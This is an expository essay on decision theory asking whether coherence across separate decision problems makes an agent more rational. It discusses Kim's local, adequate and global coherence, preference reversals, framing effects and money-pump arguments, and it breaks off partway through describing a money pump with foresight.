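# Coherence across decision problems: how far it makes an agent more rational, and in which sense

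## The question, and what "more rational" could mean

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind the choices of an agent, usually a person, who can deliberate and act. Its usual test of rationality is coherence, which requires the agent's preferences and beliefs to fit together according to a few formal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A person's preferences can be coherent within each choice she makes but conflict from one choice to another. It is an open question whether removing such conflicts across more and more choices makes her more rational.

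Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, studied conflicts of this kind. The philosopher Brian Kim (2014) takes his main example in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* from their work. College students compared pairs of job offers that differed only in salary and vacation. Job A paid $31,500 a year with 15 vacation days, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5. In a choice task, the students said which offer they preferred or that they were indifferent. After some distractions, they did a matching task. They saw Job A again beside Job C, which had 5 vacation days and no salary listed, and filled in the salary that would make them indifferent between the two. Most of them preferred B in the choice task but then named a salary above $36,500 for C, which implied that they preferred A to B.

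A student who writes $40,000 is indifferent between Job A and a job with 5 vacation days that pays $40,000. Job B also has 5 vacation days but pays only $36,500, so she should prefer Job A to Job B. The same holds for any figure above $36,500. Choosing Job B would imply that ten days of vacation are worth less than $5,000 to her, while writing $40,000 implies that they are worth $8,500.

Psychologists call this a preference reversal, in which a person ranks the same two options in opposite ways depending on the form of the question. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began documenting such reversals in the late 1960s, and Kim reports that later researchers have reproduced them many times, in laboratories and in real betting. Fischer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the purpose of each task. People give more weight to the most prominent attribute, presumably salary in the job offers,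 when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal.

### Decision problems, preferences and expected utility

A decision problem consists of a set of available acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. In the choice task, the acts are accepting A and accepting B, and there is no uncertainty about the world because the terms of both offers are fixed. Most philosophers take preferring B to A to mean judging B more desirable or more worthy of choice. Many economists take it to mean being disposed to choose B over A, and this difference affects one of the rules below.

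Local coherence is coherence among the preferences and beliefs an agent uses in one decision problem. Cross-problem coherence is coherence between those she uses in different problems. Taking Job B in the choice task and answering $40,000 in the matching task are each locally coherent. A student who gives both answers lacks cross-problem coherence, because she values the same ten days at two different amounts. Kim requires coherence only among preferences held at the same time, so a student who learned something between the tasks and changed her mind would not violate the requirement.

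Most decision problems involve uncertainty, and for these the orthodox theory tells the agent to prefer the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

The sum runs over all the states. P is the agent's credence that a state obtains, which is her degree of belief from 0 to 1. The utility u measures how desirable she finds a consequence. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The numbers in the table are made up.

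| Act | No rain (credence 0.7) | Rain (credence 0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroll without umbrella | Very comfortable: 1 | Miserable and wet: 0 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
| Stroll with umbrella | Comfortable: 0.8 | Comfortable: 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

She should take the umbrella, but if her credence in rain fell below 0.2, she should leave it at home. Her utility of 0.8 for a comfortable stroll means that she is indifferent between that stroll for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of a very comfortable stroll and a 20% chance of a miserable one. Frank Ramsey proposed this way of measuring utility in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built their theory on it. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, so a scale from 1 to 5 would turn 0.8 into 4.2 without changing the ranking of the two acts.

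The formula fits an agent only if her preferences obey certain axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept when the options are two investment portfolios, but much harder when they are two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. But a person may have no preference between some options if a preference is a judgment, and many philosophers hold that she can be rational without forming one.

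Transitivity requires that if an agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Kim's example of a failure is a traveller who prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore, and Singapore to London. In a harder case, a buyer compares car A with car B by speed, B with C by safety, and A with C by beauty, because a different feature stands out in each pair. Larry Temkin and others have argued that such a buyer is not obliged to have transitive preferences. John Broome replies that a fully described option has the same desirability whatever it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer would be getting, the description should include that difference.

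Independence requires that a part shared by two options make no difference to which one the agent prefers. In the standard test, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

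Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 pays $2,400 for certain, and also prefer L3 to L4, where either choice could leave them with nothing. In each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without it L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. No assignment of utilities yields both preferences. If u($0) = 0, preferring L2 to L1 requires that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite. Many people who see this still find nothing irrational in holding both preferences, which is why the case is called a paradox.

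Each of the two preferences is consistent with some utility function on its own. They conflict only when the two decision problems are considered together, as with the job offers. The traveller's cycle is a local failure if she considers all three cities in one decision, and a cross-problem failure if she compares them two at a time in separate decisions. So the axioms do not specify how many of an agent's choices must satisfy them jointly.

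Expected utility theory also rules out preferring a dominated option, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect or state the agent cares about, and better in none. Kim describes two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. That bet is dominated for anyone who minds being flogged. The inference from the matching task also assumed that people don't prefer dominated options, since it required that nobody prefer the lower of two salaries when the vacation days are equal. Kim reports that Cubitt, Munro and Starmer tested this assumption in 2004 and found that violations of it could not explain preference reversals.

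### Kim's question

Kim doubts that there is good reason to demand that people be coherent across decision problems as far as their abilities and circumstances allow. In footnote 19 of his paper, he asks why anyone should be as coherent as humanly possible, what it would achieve, and in what sense people do better as they become coherent across more decision problems. If they do better, he asks, "Are we being more rational or are we exhibiting other virtues?" He mentions one possible answer, that each gain in coherence brings a person nearer to an ideal of complete coherence, but sets it aside because he has argued that the ideal does not apply to human beings.

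Whether extra coherence improves an agent is a separate question from whether it makes the agent more rational. Someone who always puts the same price on a day off is easier to employ and to plan a holiday with. This reliability is worth having, but a person could arguably lack it without reasoning badly. Kim cites the essayist G. K. Chesterton, who thought that people who keep changing their goals miss the joys of commitment, but granted that their position was rational.

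Kim thinks that incoherent agents differ too much to share a single label. He calls the traveller with the cycle of cities unintelligible, since it is hard to say what she values. He calls the bettor who looks only at the money, and so is indifferent to the flogging, myopic, because his preference makes sense given his goal but he has not reflected on whether to have a broader one. He calls people who reverse their preferences between the choice and matching tasks flip-floppers. He considers them irrational in some sense, but he is unsure whether it is reasonable to demand coherence across decision problems, and he suspects that the answer depends on how the problems are related. He compares being rational to being competent, since we naturally ask how competent someone is and at what.

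### Four standards, and good luck

A claim that coherence makes someone more rational can mean several things, depending on the standard.

Instrumental rationality consists in taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. "Suitable" can refer to the facts or to what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and pours tonic into what she takes to be gin, though the bottle holds petrol. Given her beliefs, this is a suitable means to her end, but in fact it defeats that end. Expected utility theory uses her credences, so its assessment of her choice depends on what she believes. Whether a means is suitable can also depend on which ends one counts. A man whose strongest desire is for health decides out of habit to smoke, and lights a cigarette. Lighting it serves his intention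 to smoke but not his desires taken as a whole.

An agent is structurally rational when its attitudes fit together, whether or not each of them is well supported. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should give up, but they can agree, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that he should not hold both. Cyclic preferences fail the same standard, as do credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.41 in its negation, because they add up to more than 1. Philosophers contrast structural with substantive rationality, which Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, explains as responding correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what one's evidence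 supports. According to Fogal and Worsnip's *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, anyone who wants to link rationality with reasons needs both this distinction and the one between subjective and objective reasons. Some philosophers reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind.

Instrumental and structural rationality overlap. Someone who intends an end and believes a certain step is necessary for it, but does not intend that step, has attitudes that clash and is also failing to pursue her end. Expected utility theory appears to merge the two kinds of rationality, because an agent whose preferences obey the axioms can be described as choosing the best means to what she values. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that preferences can be consistent in many ways, and that perhaps some of these do not amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

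Kim uses "all-things-considered rationality" for the widest form of coherence. An agent has it if and only if she has one coherent set of preferences, determined by her beliefs and desires about every possible state and consequence. These consequences include coming to own a donkey in a blue hat, since the donkey might one day be a lottery prize. This standard is far more demanding than local coherence, but it still places no limits on what the agent wants. The entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes can be coherent both locally and as a whole.

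What an agent has most reason to do depends on every reason that counts, including reasons that bear on the ends themselves. On theories that base reasons on what is of value independently of anyone's desires, the madman has most reason not to press the button. Theories that base reasons on desire can imply that he ought to press it. Philosophers also disagree about whether facts unknown to the agent count. In an example of Broome's, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing this. She has decisive reason not to eat it if all the facts count, but she may have no such reason if only her evidence counts. On either view, it would not be irrational for her to eat it.

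Whether a choice turns out well is a separate question from whether it meets any of these standards. If Lois eats the fish and happens not to fall ill, the salmonella was still a reason not to eat it. A gambler who puts his life savings on a horse and wins gets a good result from a choice he had strong reasons not to make. Conversely, the walker who leaves her umbrella at home because her credence in rain is 0.1 has chosen correctly by the formula even if she gets soaked.

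The phrase "all things considered" can mislead readers of this literature because writers use it in different senses. Kim applies it to coherence over every state and consequence. Others use it for what all the reasons together support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality, for example, describes a person who believes that she ought, all things considered, to do something but does not intend to do it. Daniel Hausman, whom Kim also discusses, uses the phrase for preferences that are total comparative evaluations of the options. The madman with the button can be rational all things considered in Kim's sense even though, on a value-based theory, he is doing what he ought not to do, all things considered.

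An invented case shows how the standards can differ. Mara has the two job offers and one dominant aim, to pay off a debt quickly. She takes Job B but stands by her matching answer of $40,000, which values ten days of vacation at $8,500. Her doctor has told her she needs long periods of rest. Suppose health matters whatever she wants, and the reasons favour Job A on the evidence she has. A month later the company that offered Job A goes bankrupt, which nobody could have foreseen. Now suppose she notices the conflict between her answers and lowers the matching figure to $34,000, which values the ten days at $2,500.

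| Standard | Mara takes B and stands by $40,000 | Mara takes B and lowers the figure to $34,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental rationality, given her aim | Met | Met |
| Structural rationality within the choice | Met | Met |
| Structural rationality across the two tasks | Not met | Met |
| All-things-considered rationality (Kim) | Not met | Not met, unless all her other preferences fit too |
| What she has most reason to do, on her evidence | Not met | Not met |
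| A good result | Yes, by luck | Yes, by luck |

The revision makes Mara coherent across one more pair of decision problems, and only one entry in the table clearly changes. She still takes the job that her reasons count against. She could also have removed the conflict by keeping the $40,000 figure and taking Job A. Her preferences would then have been just as coherent, and she would have followed the balance of her reasons, though she would have paid off her debt more slowly and, as it happened, been out of work within a month.

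## How wide the demand for coherence could reach

Mara's two valuations of her vacation conflict only if the same preferences ought to apply to both tasks. Decision theorists have usually taken this for granted, assuming that a person carries beliefs and desires from one decision to the next and draws on them each time she chooses. Kim thinks that this assumption is often false, and that without it the demand for coherence does not obviously apply beyond a single decision.

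### Judgments for one decision and standing attitudes

Kim distinguishes deliberative judgments from background attitudes. Deliberative judgments are the beliefs about states and the desires about consequences that determine an agent's preferences among the acts in a specific decision problem. Background attitudes are beliefs and desires that stay fairly stable from one decision problem to the next. Someone may desire health more than comfort when choosing between vacations, but not in general.

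The distinction hardly matters if deliberative judgments simply express background attitudes. A man who believes, while deciding what to wear, that it will rain presumably also believes it outside that decision. A coherence rule for the beliefs he uses in the decision then also applies to his standing beliefs. Kim argues that decision theorists have tacitly relied on this link in holding both that instrumental rationality requires only coherence within a decision problem and that the same requirement extends to background attitudes.

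Experiments such as the one with the job offers weaken the link. If people construct preferences to fit the task in front of them, a preference formed in one task may not express anything more lasting. Kim rejects both views on this ground. People can construct their preferences well or badly, so an account of instrumental rationality has to cover how they construct them as well as whether the finished preferences are coherent. And a rule for the preferences someone uses in one decision no longer automatically applies to the rest of her attitudes.

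Perhaps a person's preferences ought to fit together across decisions, even if they often don't. Kim therefore considers three principles that might settle how far coherence should extend.

| Kim's principle | What it requires | The kind of rationality that results |
|---|---|---|
| Global coherence | Across all decision problems, an agent's preferences should be coherent with one another | All-things-considered: one coherent set of preferences, based on her beliefs and desires about every possible state and consequence |
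| Adequate coherence | For each decision problem, her preferences should take in her beliefs and desires about all the relevant states and consequences | All-things-relevant: a coherent set for each problem, covering whatever is relevant by her own lights |
| Local coherence | For each decision problem, her preferences need take in only the states and consequences that she has marked as relevant | All-else-neglected: a coherent set for each problem, covering only what she has marked |

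Adequate and local coherence both apply within a single decision problem. They differ in how much the agent has to take into account there.

### Global coherence and the limits of human thought

Global coherence has some intuitive support. Suppose Steve, the agent in most of Kim's examples, prefers seafood to steak while planning his summer vacation. If he later chooses between two lunches that differ only in that one is excellent seafood and the other excellent steak, it seems he ought to prefer the seafood. One could also regard all his decisions as parts of one large decision about how to live, in which case his preferences in the small decisions should fit his preferences among whole ways of living.

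Kim's argument that global coherence cannot bind human beings runs as follows:

1. Global coherence requires an agent to have a single coherent set of preferences that she can use in any decision problem.
2. Decision problems can be about anything, so any state or consequence might matter in one of them.
3. Her preferences therefore have to rest on beliefs and desires about complete states and complete consequences. A complete state answers every question she could raise about the world, from whether corn grows on the eastern shore of Lake Winnebago to where every particle is. A complete consequence does the same for what may happen to her.
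4. The propositions that describe complete states and consequences are too complex for human beings to grasp, and people cannot have preferences about what they cannot grasp.
5. "Ought" implies "can": a requirement applies only to those who are able to engage in the activity it governs.
6. So global coherence does not apply to human beings.

In Kim's comparison, a man asks a friend to rank several alarms by how startling dogs would find them, and insists that the ranking be transitive. The alarms make only high-frequency sounds that people cannot hear. Insisting on transitivity is silly because the friend has no judgments that the rule could apply to.

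One objection to step 4 is that a person could consider a complete state bit by bit, for example by judging an object's size and then its colour. Kim replies that separate judgments do not combine into a judgment about the whole. Suppose someone thinks that half the balls in an urn are large and that half are red. Her credence that a given ball is both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how she thinks size and colour are correlated. Desires also fail to combine, because the things people value interact. A ranking of jobs by salary and a ranking by location do not yield an overall ranking. To rank the jobs overall, a person has to consider salary and location together, and to evaluate a complete consequence she would have to consider everything together.

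### Whether an unattainable ideal can still apply

Many writers on ideal rationality reject step 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes two kinds of theory. One kind dismisses human limits as irrelevant to how people ought to reason, and the other tries to accommodate them. The debate between the two is mostly about belief, where the usual ideal is probabilistic coherence, which requires a person's credences to obey the laws of probability. Nobody can meet this ideal, because it requires a credence of 1 in every truth of logic.

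Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that ideals of this kind can still matter for human beings, though nobody should be blamed for falling short of them. People call someone with paranoid schizophrenia irrational without implying that he could do better, so the ordinary notion of rationality does not seem to follow the rule that "ought" implies "can". Everyday judgments rate people along dimensions such as freedom from wishful thinking, and the far end of such a dimension may be out of human reach. Christensen draws a comparison with cars, which cannot be perfectly efficient but are better, other things being equal, the closer they come.

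This is relevant to the answer Kim set aside, that each gain in coherence brings a person closer to an ideal. If Christensen is right, an ideal can apply to people who will never reach it.

Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* offers a way for both sides to be right. What someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements are compatible because only the second treats her lateness as fixed. Carr suggests that ideal and everyday assessments of belief use the same ranking, but that everyday assessments also treat limits such as memory and computing power as fixed. "Ought" therefore implies "can" in everyday assessments but not in ideal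 ones. Carr writes about belief, but some of the points also apply to practical rationality, where the ideal norms include transitive and complete preferences.

Carr also argues that the everyday assessments are less fundamental, because the limits that people treat as fixed vary with context and convention. Kim has a similar worry about a proposal he credits to an anonymous reviewer, the vague demand that people be as coherent as their abilities and circumstances allow. Adopting it would replace a fixed standard of ideal rationality with one that varies, so he postpones it, though he ends up accepting a similar view.

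The alarms are the better comparison when a person has no preferences for coherence to govern, and the cars are better when she has some. Nobody has preferences over complete descriptions of the world, so the alarms fit that case. But a student who chose Job B and then wrote $40,000 has expressed two preferences about matters she understands well. She could obey a rule against conflicts among the preferences people actually have, at least in this instance, even if nobody could obey it everywhere. Kim's six steps don't rule out such a rule. He objects to limiting the demand to some set of decision problems because he sees no principled way to choose the set.

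The comparison with cars also assumes that getting closer to the ideal is worth something. Julia Staffel defends this assumption in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), which Jackson reviews in *Settling the Unsettled*. Staffel holds that approaching rational credences is like learning a language, where every bit of progress brings some benefit, rather than like competing for a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing. However, her theory evaluates thinkers from the outside, and she denies that it can guide a particular person in changing her credences. Jackson finds this a little disappointing in a theory meant for imperfect thinkers. Staffel's earlier paper *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017) gives a reason for her caution, arguing that following the rules for ideal agents does not always lead to the best outcomes for non-ideal ones.

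Christensen himself has come to doubt that coherence is the right ideal. Suppose he proves a theorem, checks the proof several times, and then hears from a trusted colleague that a friend has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who drink it reason badly without noticing. Coherence requires him to have a credence of 1 in the theorem, since it is a truth of logic. Yet it would be highly irrational for him to stay certain of it, even if he happens to be immune and the proof is sound. Christensen thinks that a mild version of this doubt is appropriate for anyone who might have made a mistake. So adopting the credence that coherence requires could sometimes make his beliefs less rational, and this objection does not depend on the ideal being out of reach.

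### Adequate coherence and the game of chess

A natural way to make the demand more realistic is to leave out irrelevant possibilities, as adequate coherence does. Someone choosing between chicken and fish doesn't need to consider owning a donkey in a blue hat. Kim counts a possibility as relevant if considering it could affect the agent's reasonable preferences, meaning those her beliefs and desires justify. By this test, the restaurant's cleanliness is relevant to the choice of dinner, and the donkey usually isn't.

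This makes some decisions manageable, such as whether to open a door with the left or the right hand, but not decisions in chess. A player's ranking of her possible moves could change with any of her opponent's possible replies, her own answers to those replies, and so on. If thirty moves were open at every turn, there would be 810,000 sequences after four turns, and each might matter by her own standards. Deciding how to spend a weekend is no easier, because the choice affects a person's family, her work and anyone she meets, and each effect has further effects. Kim concludes that adequate coherence is as far beyond human beings as global coherence.

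The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms Kim takes as standard, admitted that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess in accordance with the theory, even after cutting the states and acts down to the narrowest reasonable limits. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified situations with few enough acts and outcomes for the agent to survey them all. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued that people need something like this in practice. A gambler must be able to decide how to play one game without deciding all his future games, and a businessman must be able to bid for a job without a complete strategy for his firm. They have to divide the future into "the current problem" and "the rest", and settle each separately. Kim presents his own theory as an attempt to explain what small worlds must be.

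One could adapt Christensen's reply to chess, since perfect play can be the standard for judging a move even though nobody achieves it. But a player also has to stop thinking and move, and that standard doesn't help her decide when.

### Local coherence and the role of goals

Kim's solution is to let the agent restrict the problem. Under local coherence, the agent treats some states and consequences as relevant and neglects the others, even if she cares about them. When Steve decides where to eat, the cheapest meal is best if he considers only price, and the fastest is best if he considers only time. Adequate coherence would require him to consider both, along with everything else he cares about.

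An agent can mark what is relevant by adopting a goal. Kim describes how she gets from her standing values to preferences for the decision at hand:

1. She starts with values, which are fairly stable desires for properties such as wealth, leisure and health. Each value ranks outcomes only when everything else about them is equal.
2. She adopts a goal, and this selects the values that count. If all she wants is to be on time for a meeting, she can ignore whether she arrives sweaty or missing a shoe.
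3. When several values count, she uses the goal to weigh them against each other. Suppose she wants her weekends free for family and friends and, provided she has that, as much wealth as possible. She should then prefer free weekends to a higher income. If she wants as much wealth as possible provided that she has one meal a week with them, she should give wealth more weight, although the values in play are the same.

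In Kim's fullest example, a runner who has not trained properly for a marathon decides to do everything in his power to finish, so long as he suffers no lasting physical damage. This goal makes success and health the values that count. He can finish or drop out, and he can end up healthy, in temporary pain or with permanent damage, which makes six possible consequences. His values alone imply that finishing healthy is best and dropping out with permanent damage is worst, but they don't determine whether finishing with permanent damage is better than dropping out healthy. Given his goal, he should rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with permanent damage.

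If he had resolved to finish no matter what, it would be irrational for him to care more about avoiding mild pain than about finishing. Standard expected utility theory has no such rule, because it allows any desires that a utility function can represent. Under Kim's minimal standard, an agent's preferences in a decision problem must be coherent and permitted by her goal. This is stricter than the standard theory about preferences within one decision problem, but it requires less consistency between preferences in different problems.

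This account of goals covers consequences but not states. For simplicity, Kim assumes that the relevant states can be restricted in some way, and he refers to other work for how people should construct their beliefs. That assumption matters a great deal for the chess player, because nearly every line of play bears on her goal of winning, even though that goal is about as narrow as a goal can be.

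### Three orders of assessment

Kim acknowledges that the minimal standard is too weak to be a full account of rationality, and he adds further levels to it. Steve is first-order rational if he has coherent and properly constructed preferences for the decision he faces, such as where to eat. He is second-order rational if he meets the same standard when deciding whether to choose a restaurant for health, speed or both. A third-order decision concerns a group of decisions, which can be small or very large. For instance, Steve might decide what he should aim for whenever he picks a goal for lunch. Since a person can succeed at one level and fail at another, Kim gives up the idea that people are simply rational or not.

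Steve's goal is to make as much money as possible, and he is indifferent between two equally lucrative bets although one brings a flogging. His indifference is first-order rational given that goal, but Kim thinks the goal itself was a mistake. Steve could have aimed to make money while minimizing physical pain, and that broader goal would never have left him worse off by his own lights, however events unfolded. The right goal is less clear if one bet offers untold wealth and the other sustained euphoria. Kim leaves open whether Steve should then aim for wealth, euphoria or both.

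Kim argues that letting people limit their concerns in any way they like is not too lenient, because they have to leave things out, and what they leave out can still count at a higher level. For example, Steve dresses only for comfort one morning, and then the woman he has been pining for turns up at his work. Kim holds that his choice of outfit was first-order rational. Steve may still regret it if and only if a different goal would have been best from the higher-order perspective, and a different outfit would have been best given that goal.

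However, choosing a goal is itself a decision problem, and Steve could approach it just as narrowly. If he selects goals only for the money they bring, aiming for money alone passes at the second level too, which leaves no ground for criticizing his indifference to the flogging. To prevent this, Kim has to let "by his own lights" cover Steve's dislike of pain even when Steve has left it out. In general, that means covering everything Steve cares about, which is close to requiring adequate coherence in the choice of goals. This requirement is easy to meet with the two bets because pain is the only other thing at stake. Most choices of goals involve much more, so the same difficulty arises as with chess.

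The levels could also go on forever, because Steve can always ask which goal should guide his choice of goals. Kim doubts that rationality requires people to be rational at every level, or as rational as possible, but in case it does, he suggests a way to stop. Suppose Steve is committed to being a good son and brings that goal to every higher-order decision. Each time he asks which goal to adopt, being a good son comes out best, so the goal justifies its own adoption. Kim notes that such goals are not always available, since someone prone to self-sabotage may know that aiming at something will keep him from getting it. This solution also makes the charge of leniency harder to answer, because a miser could commit himself to money at every level in the same way.

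Kim assesses the flip-flopper, who reverses her preferences between the choice and matching tasks, at all three levels. The flip-flopper may have aimed to save for the future when she chose between the jobs, and to continue her world travels when she filled in the salary. If so, she can be first-order rational in both tasks. Kim thinks she can also be second-order rational, since it isn't irrational to decide to pursue one goal in one decision and an inconsistent goal in another. At the third level she has to decide how to evaluate job offers across both tasks, and there she clearly has no coherent strategy. Kim mentions a published interview with a woman who recognized such an inconsistency and refused to change her preferences. The woman seems to have justified her refusal by taking the two tasks to have different aims.

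Cross-problem coherence thus returns as a form of third-order rationality, but Kim leaves open whether it is reasonable to demand it of the flip-flopper. The demand applies to a group of decisions, so we must again ask which decisions belong together. The choice and matching tasks plainly do, because both involve the same trade-off between salary and vacation. Steve's lunches and vacations less obviously belong together, since he might have good reason to want seafood by the sea and steak near the office.

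### Framing effects that may be rational

Preference reversals resemble framing effects, in which people value the same thing differently depending on its description. Decision theorists generally consider framing effects irrational. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes an exception for some cases in which a person values an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both fit it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that the sacrifice would be both obedience and murder.

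If preferences are about outcomes regardless of how they are described, Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice to the alternative and the alternative to the sacrifice. Bermúdez denies that this is a cycle, because he thinks people have preferences about outcomes as they frame them. Each frame highlights some reasons and obscures others, so a person who wants to consider a complicated situation fully may need more than one frame. This argument is more convincing as a defence of Agamemnon's preferences than as a guide to what he should do, because he must either sacrifice Iphigenia or refuse, and the two preferences favour opposite choices.

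Framing has a more practical use against temptation. A woman may prefer another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefer having resisted temptation to having the drink. She knows that the clear head and having resisted temptation are the same outcome described in two ways. By thinking of it as resisting temptation, she can turn down the drink and still do what she most prefers. If she made her preferences consistent by thinking only of the clear head, she would have the drink.

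Bermúdez contrasts such cases with the classic laboratory experiments, where people typically fail to see that the two options are equivalent and back down when someone points it out. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues that rational framing effects may extend further than Bermúdez assumes, even to many of the classic experiments. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, connect the debate with incomplete preferences. A student in the job-offer experiment may have had no settled view of what ten days of vacation were worth to her. If so, each task led her to form a judgment where she had none before, and she did not change her mind between them. This could excuse her for giving the two answers, but it would be harder to excuse her for standing by both once she noticed the conflict, unless, like the woman in the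 interview, she thought the tasks had different aims.

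## Money pumps: the argument from a series of bad trades

Kim finds the traveller whose preferences among cities form a cycle unintelligible. Economists and philosophers have more often made the practical objection that anyone who knows her preferences can take her money. The traveller prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore, and Singapore to London. Suppose she holds a ticket to London and a dealer offers her three swaps at $1 each.

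| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | Singapore | $1 |
| 2 | Singapore | Dubai | $2 |
| 3 | Dubai | London | $3 |

Each swap gets her a city she prefers to the one she has. After the third she holds her original ticket and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns her to where she began, or somewhere worse, for a price. The argument from the pump to irrationality has several steps:

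1. The traveller has cyclic preferences over the three cities.
2. She prefers each city by some margin, so she would pay a small sum, here $1, to swap a city she likes less for one she likes more.
3. She accepts every swap that she prefers at the moment when the dealer offers it.
4. So the dealer can get her to pay $3 for a ticket she could have kept for nothing.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
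6. If certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, whether or not the situation ever arises.
7. So cyclic preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends versions of steps 2, 5 and 6 as principles of rationality. He thinks this version of the argument fails at step 3, and he spends much of the book trying to repair it.

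### How cycles arise

People can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, retells a case of George Schumm's in which a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each box holds a red, a blue and a green ball. The second box has a nicer blue than the first, the third has a nicer green than the second, and the first has a nicer red than the third. In each comparison, she sees no difference between the two boxes in the other two colours. She therefore prefers the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

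Other cycles disappear once the options are described more fully, as Broome argued about the cars. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home is a different outcome when it is cowardly than when it isn't, so these preferences don't form a cycle. But if any difference in description made two outcomes different, nobody would ever have cyclic preferences. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

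Without step 2, the traveller could escape the pump simply by never paying for anything. If she really prefers Singapore to London, she should be willing to pay some sum, perhaps less than a cent, to make the swap.

### Foresight

Step 3 makes the traveller very short-sighted. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees what is coming can stop the pump by turning down an offer, and need not behave "as if he wore blinders". Isaac Levi also denied that the traveller must accept each trade; Rabinowicz (2006) discusses his views in *Levi on money pumps and diachronic Dutch-book arguments*. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection, that the agent trades as though every choice were her last.

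The objection is serious because a dealer who knows more than his customer can exploit her even if she is perfectly rational. Her loss counts against her preferences only if she knew about the whole series of offers beforehand. Suppose she does. She can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer, using that prediction to decide about the one before it, and continuing back to the first. At the third offer she would swap Dubai for London. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with London and $3 less, while refusing it would leave her with Singapore and $1 less. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse. She therefore accepts only the first offer, since she prefers Singapore for $1 to keeping London.

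Rabinowicz once argued that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found a pump that works despite foresight. It has three stages, and when the traveller refuses an offer, the dealer now repeats it at the next stage. Her final position depends only on how many times she trades.

| Trades made | She ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | London |
| 1 | Singapore, $1 poorer |
| 2 | Dubai, $2 poorer |
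| 3 | London, $3 poorer |

She prefers each row to the one above it. At the last stage she will accept, because one more trade moves her down a row. At the second stage she knows that she will trade at the last stage whatever she does now, so accepting still means one more trade, and she accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first stage. She makes all three trades and loses $3, although she foresaw the loss. Rabinowicz proves that this happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse her preferences. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes another series of choices in which backward induction leads such a person to defeat herself.

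This pump has a weakness of its own. By backward induction, refusing an offer is a mistake, yet the traveller has to predict that she would choose rationally even after refusing. Someone who has just made a mistake may reasonably doubt her next choice, and if she predicts a bad one, the whole calculation can change. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a pump in which every move that backward induction recommends ends the series. The version in Gustafsson's book has three offers:

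1. The traveller may pay $1 to keep her London ticket and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she may swap London for Dubai at no charge, which also ends the series.
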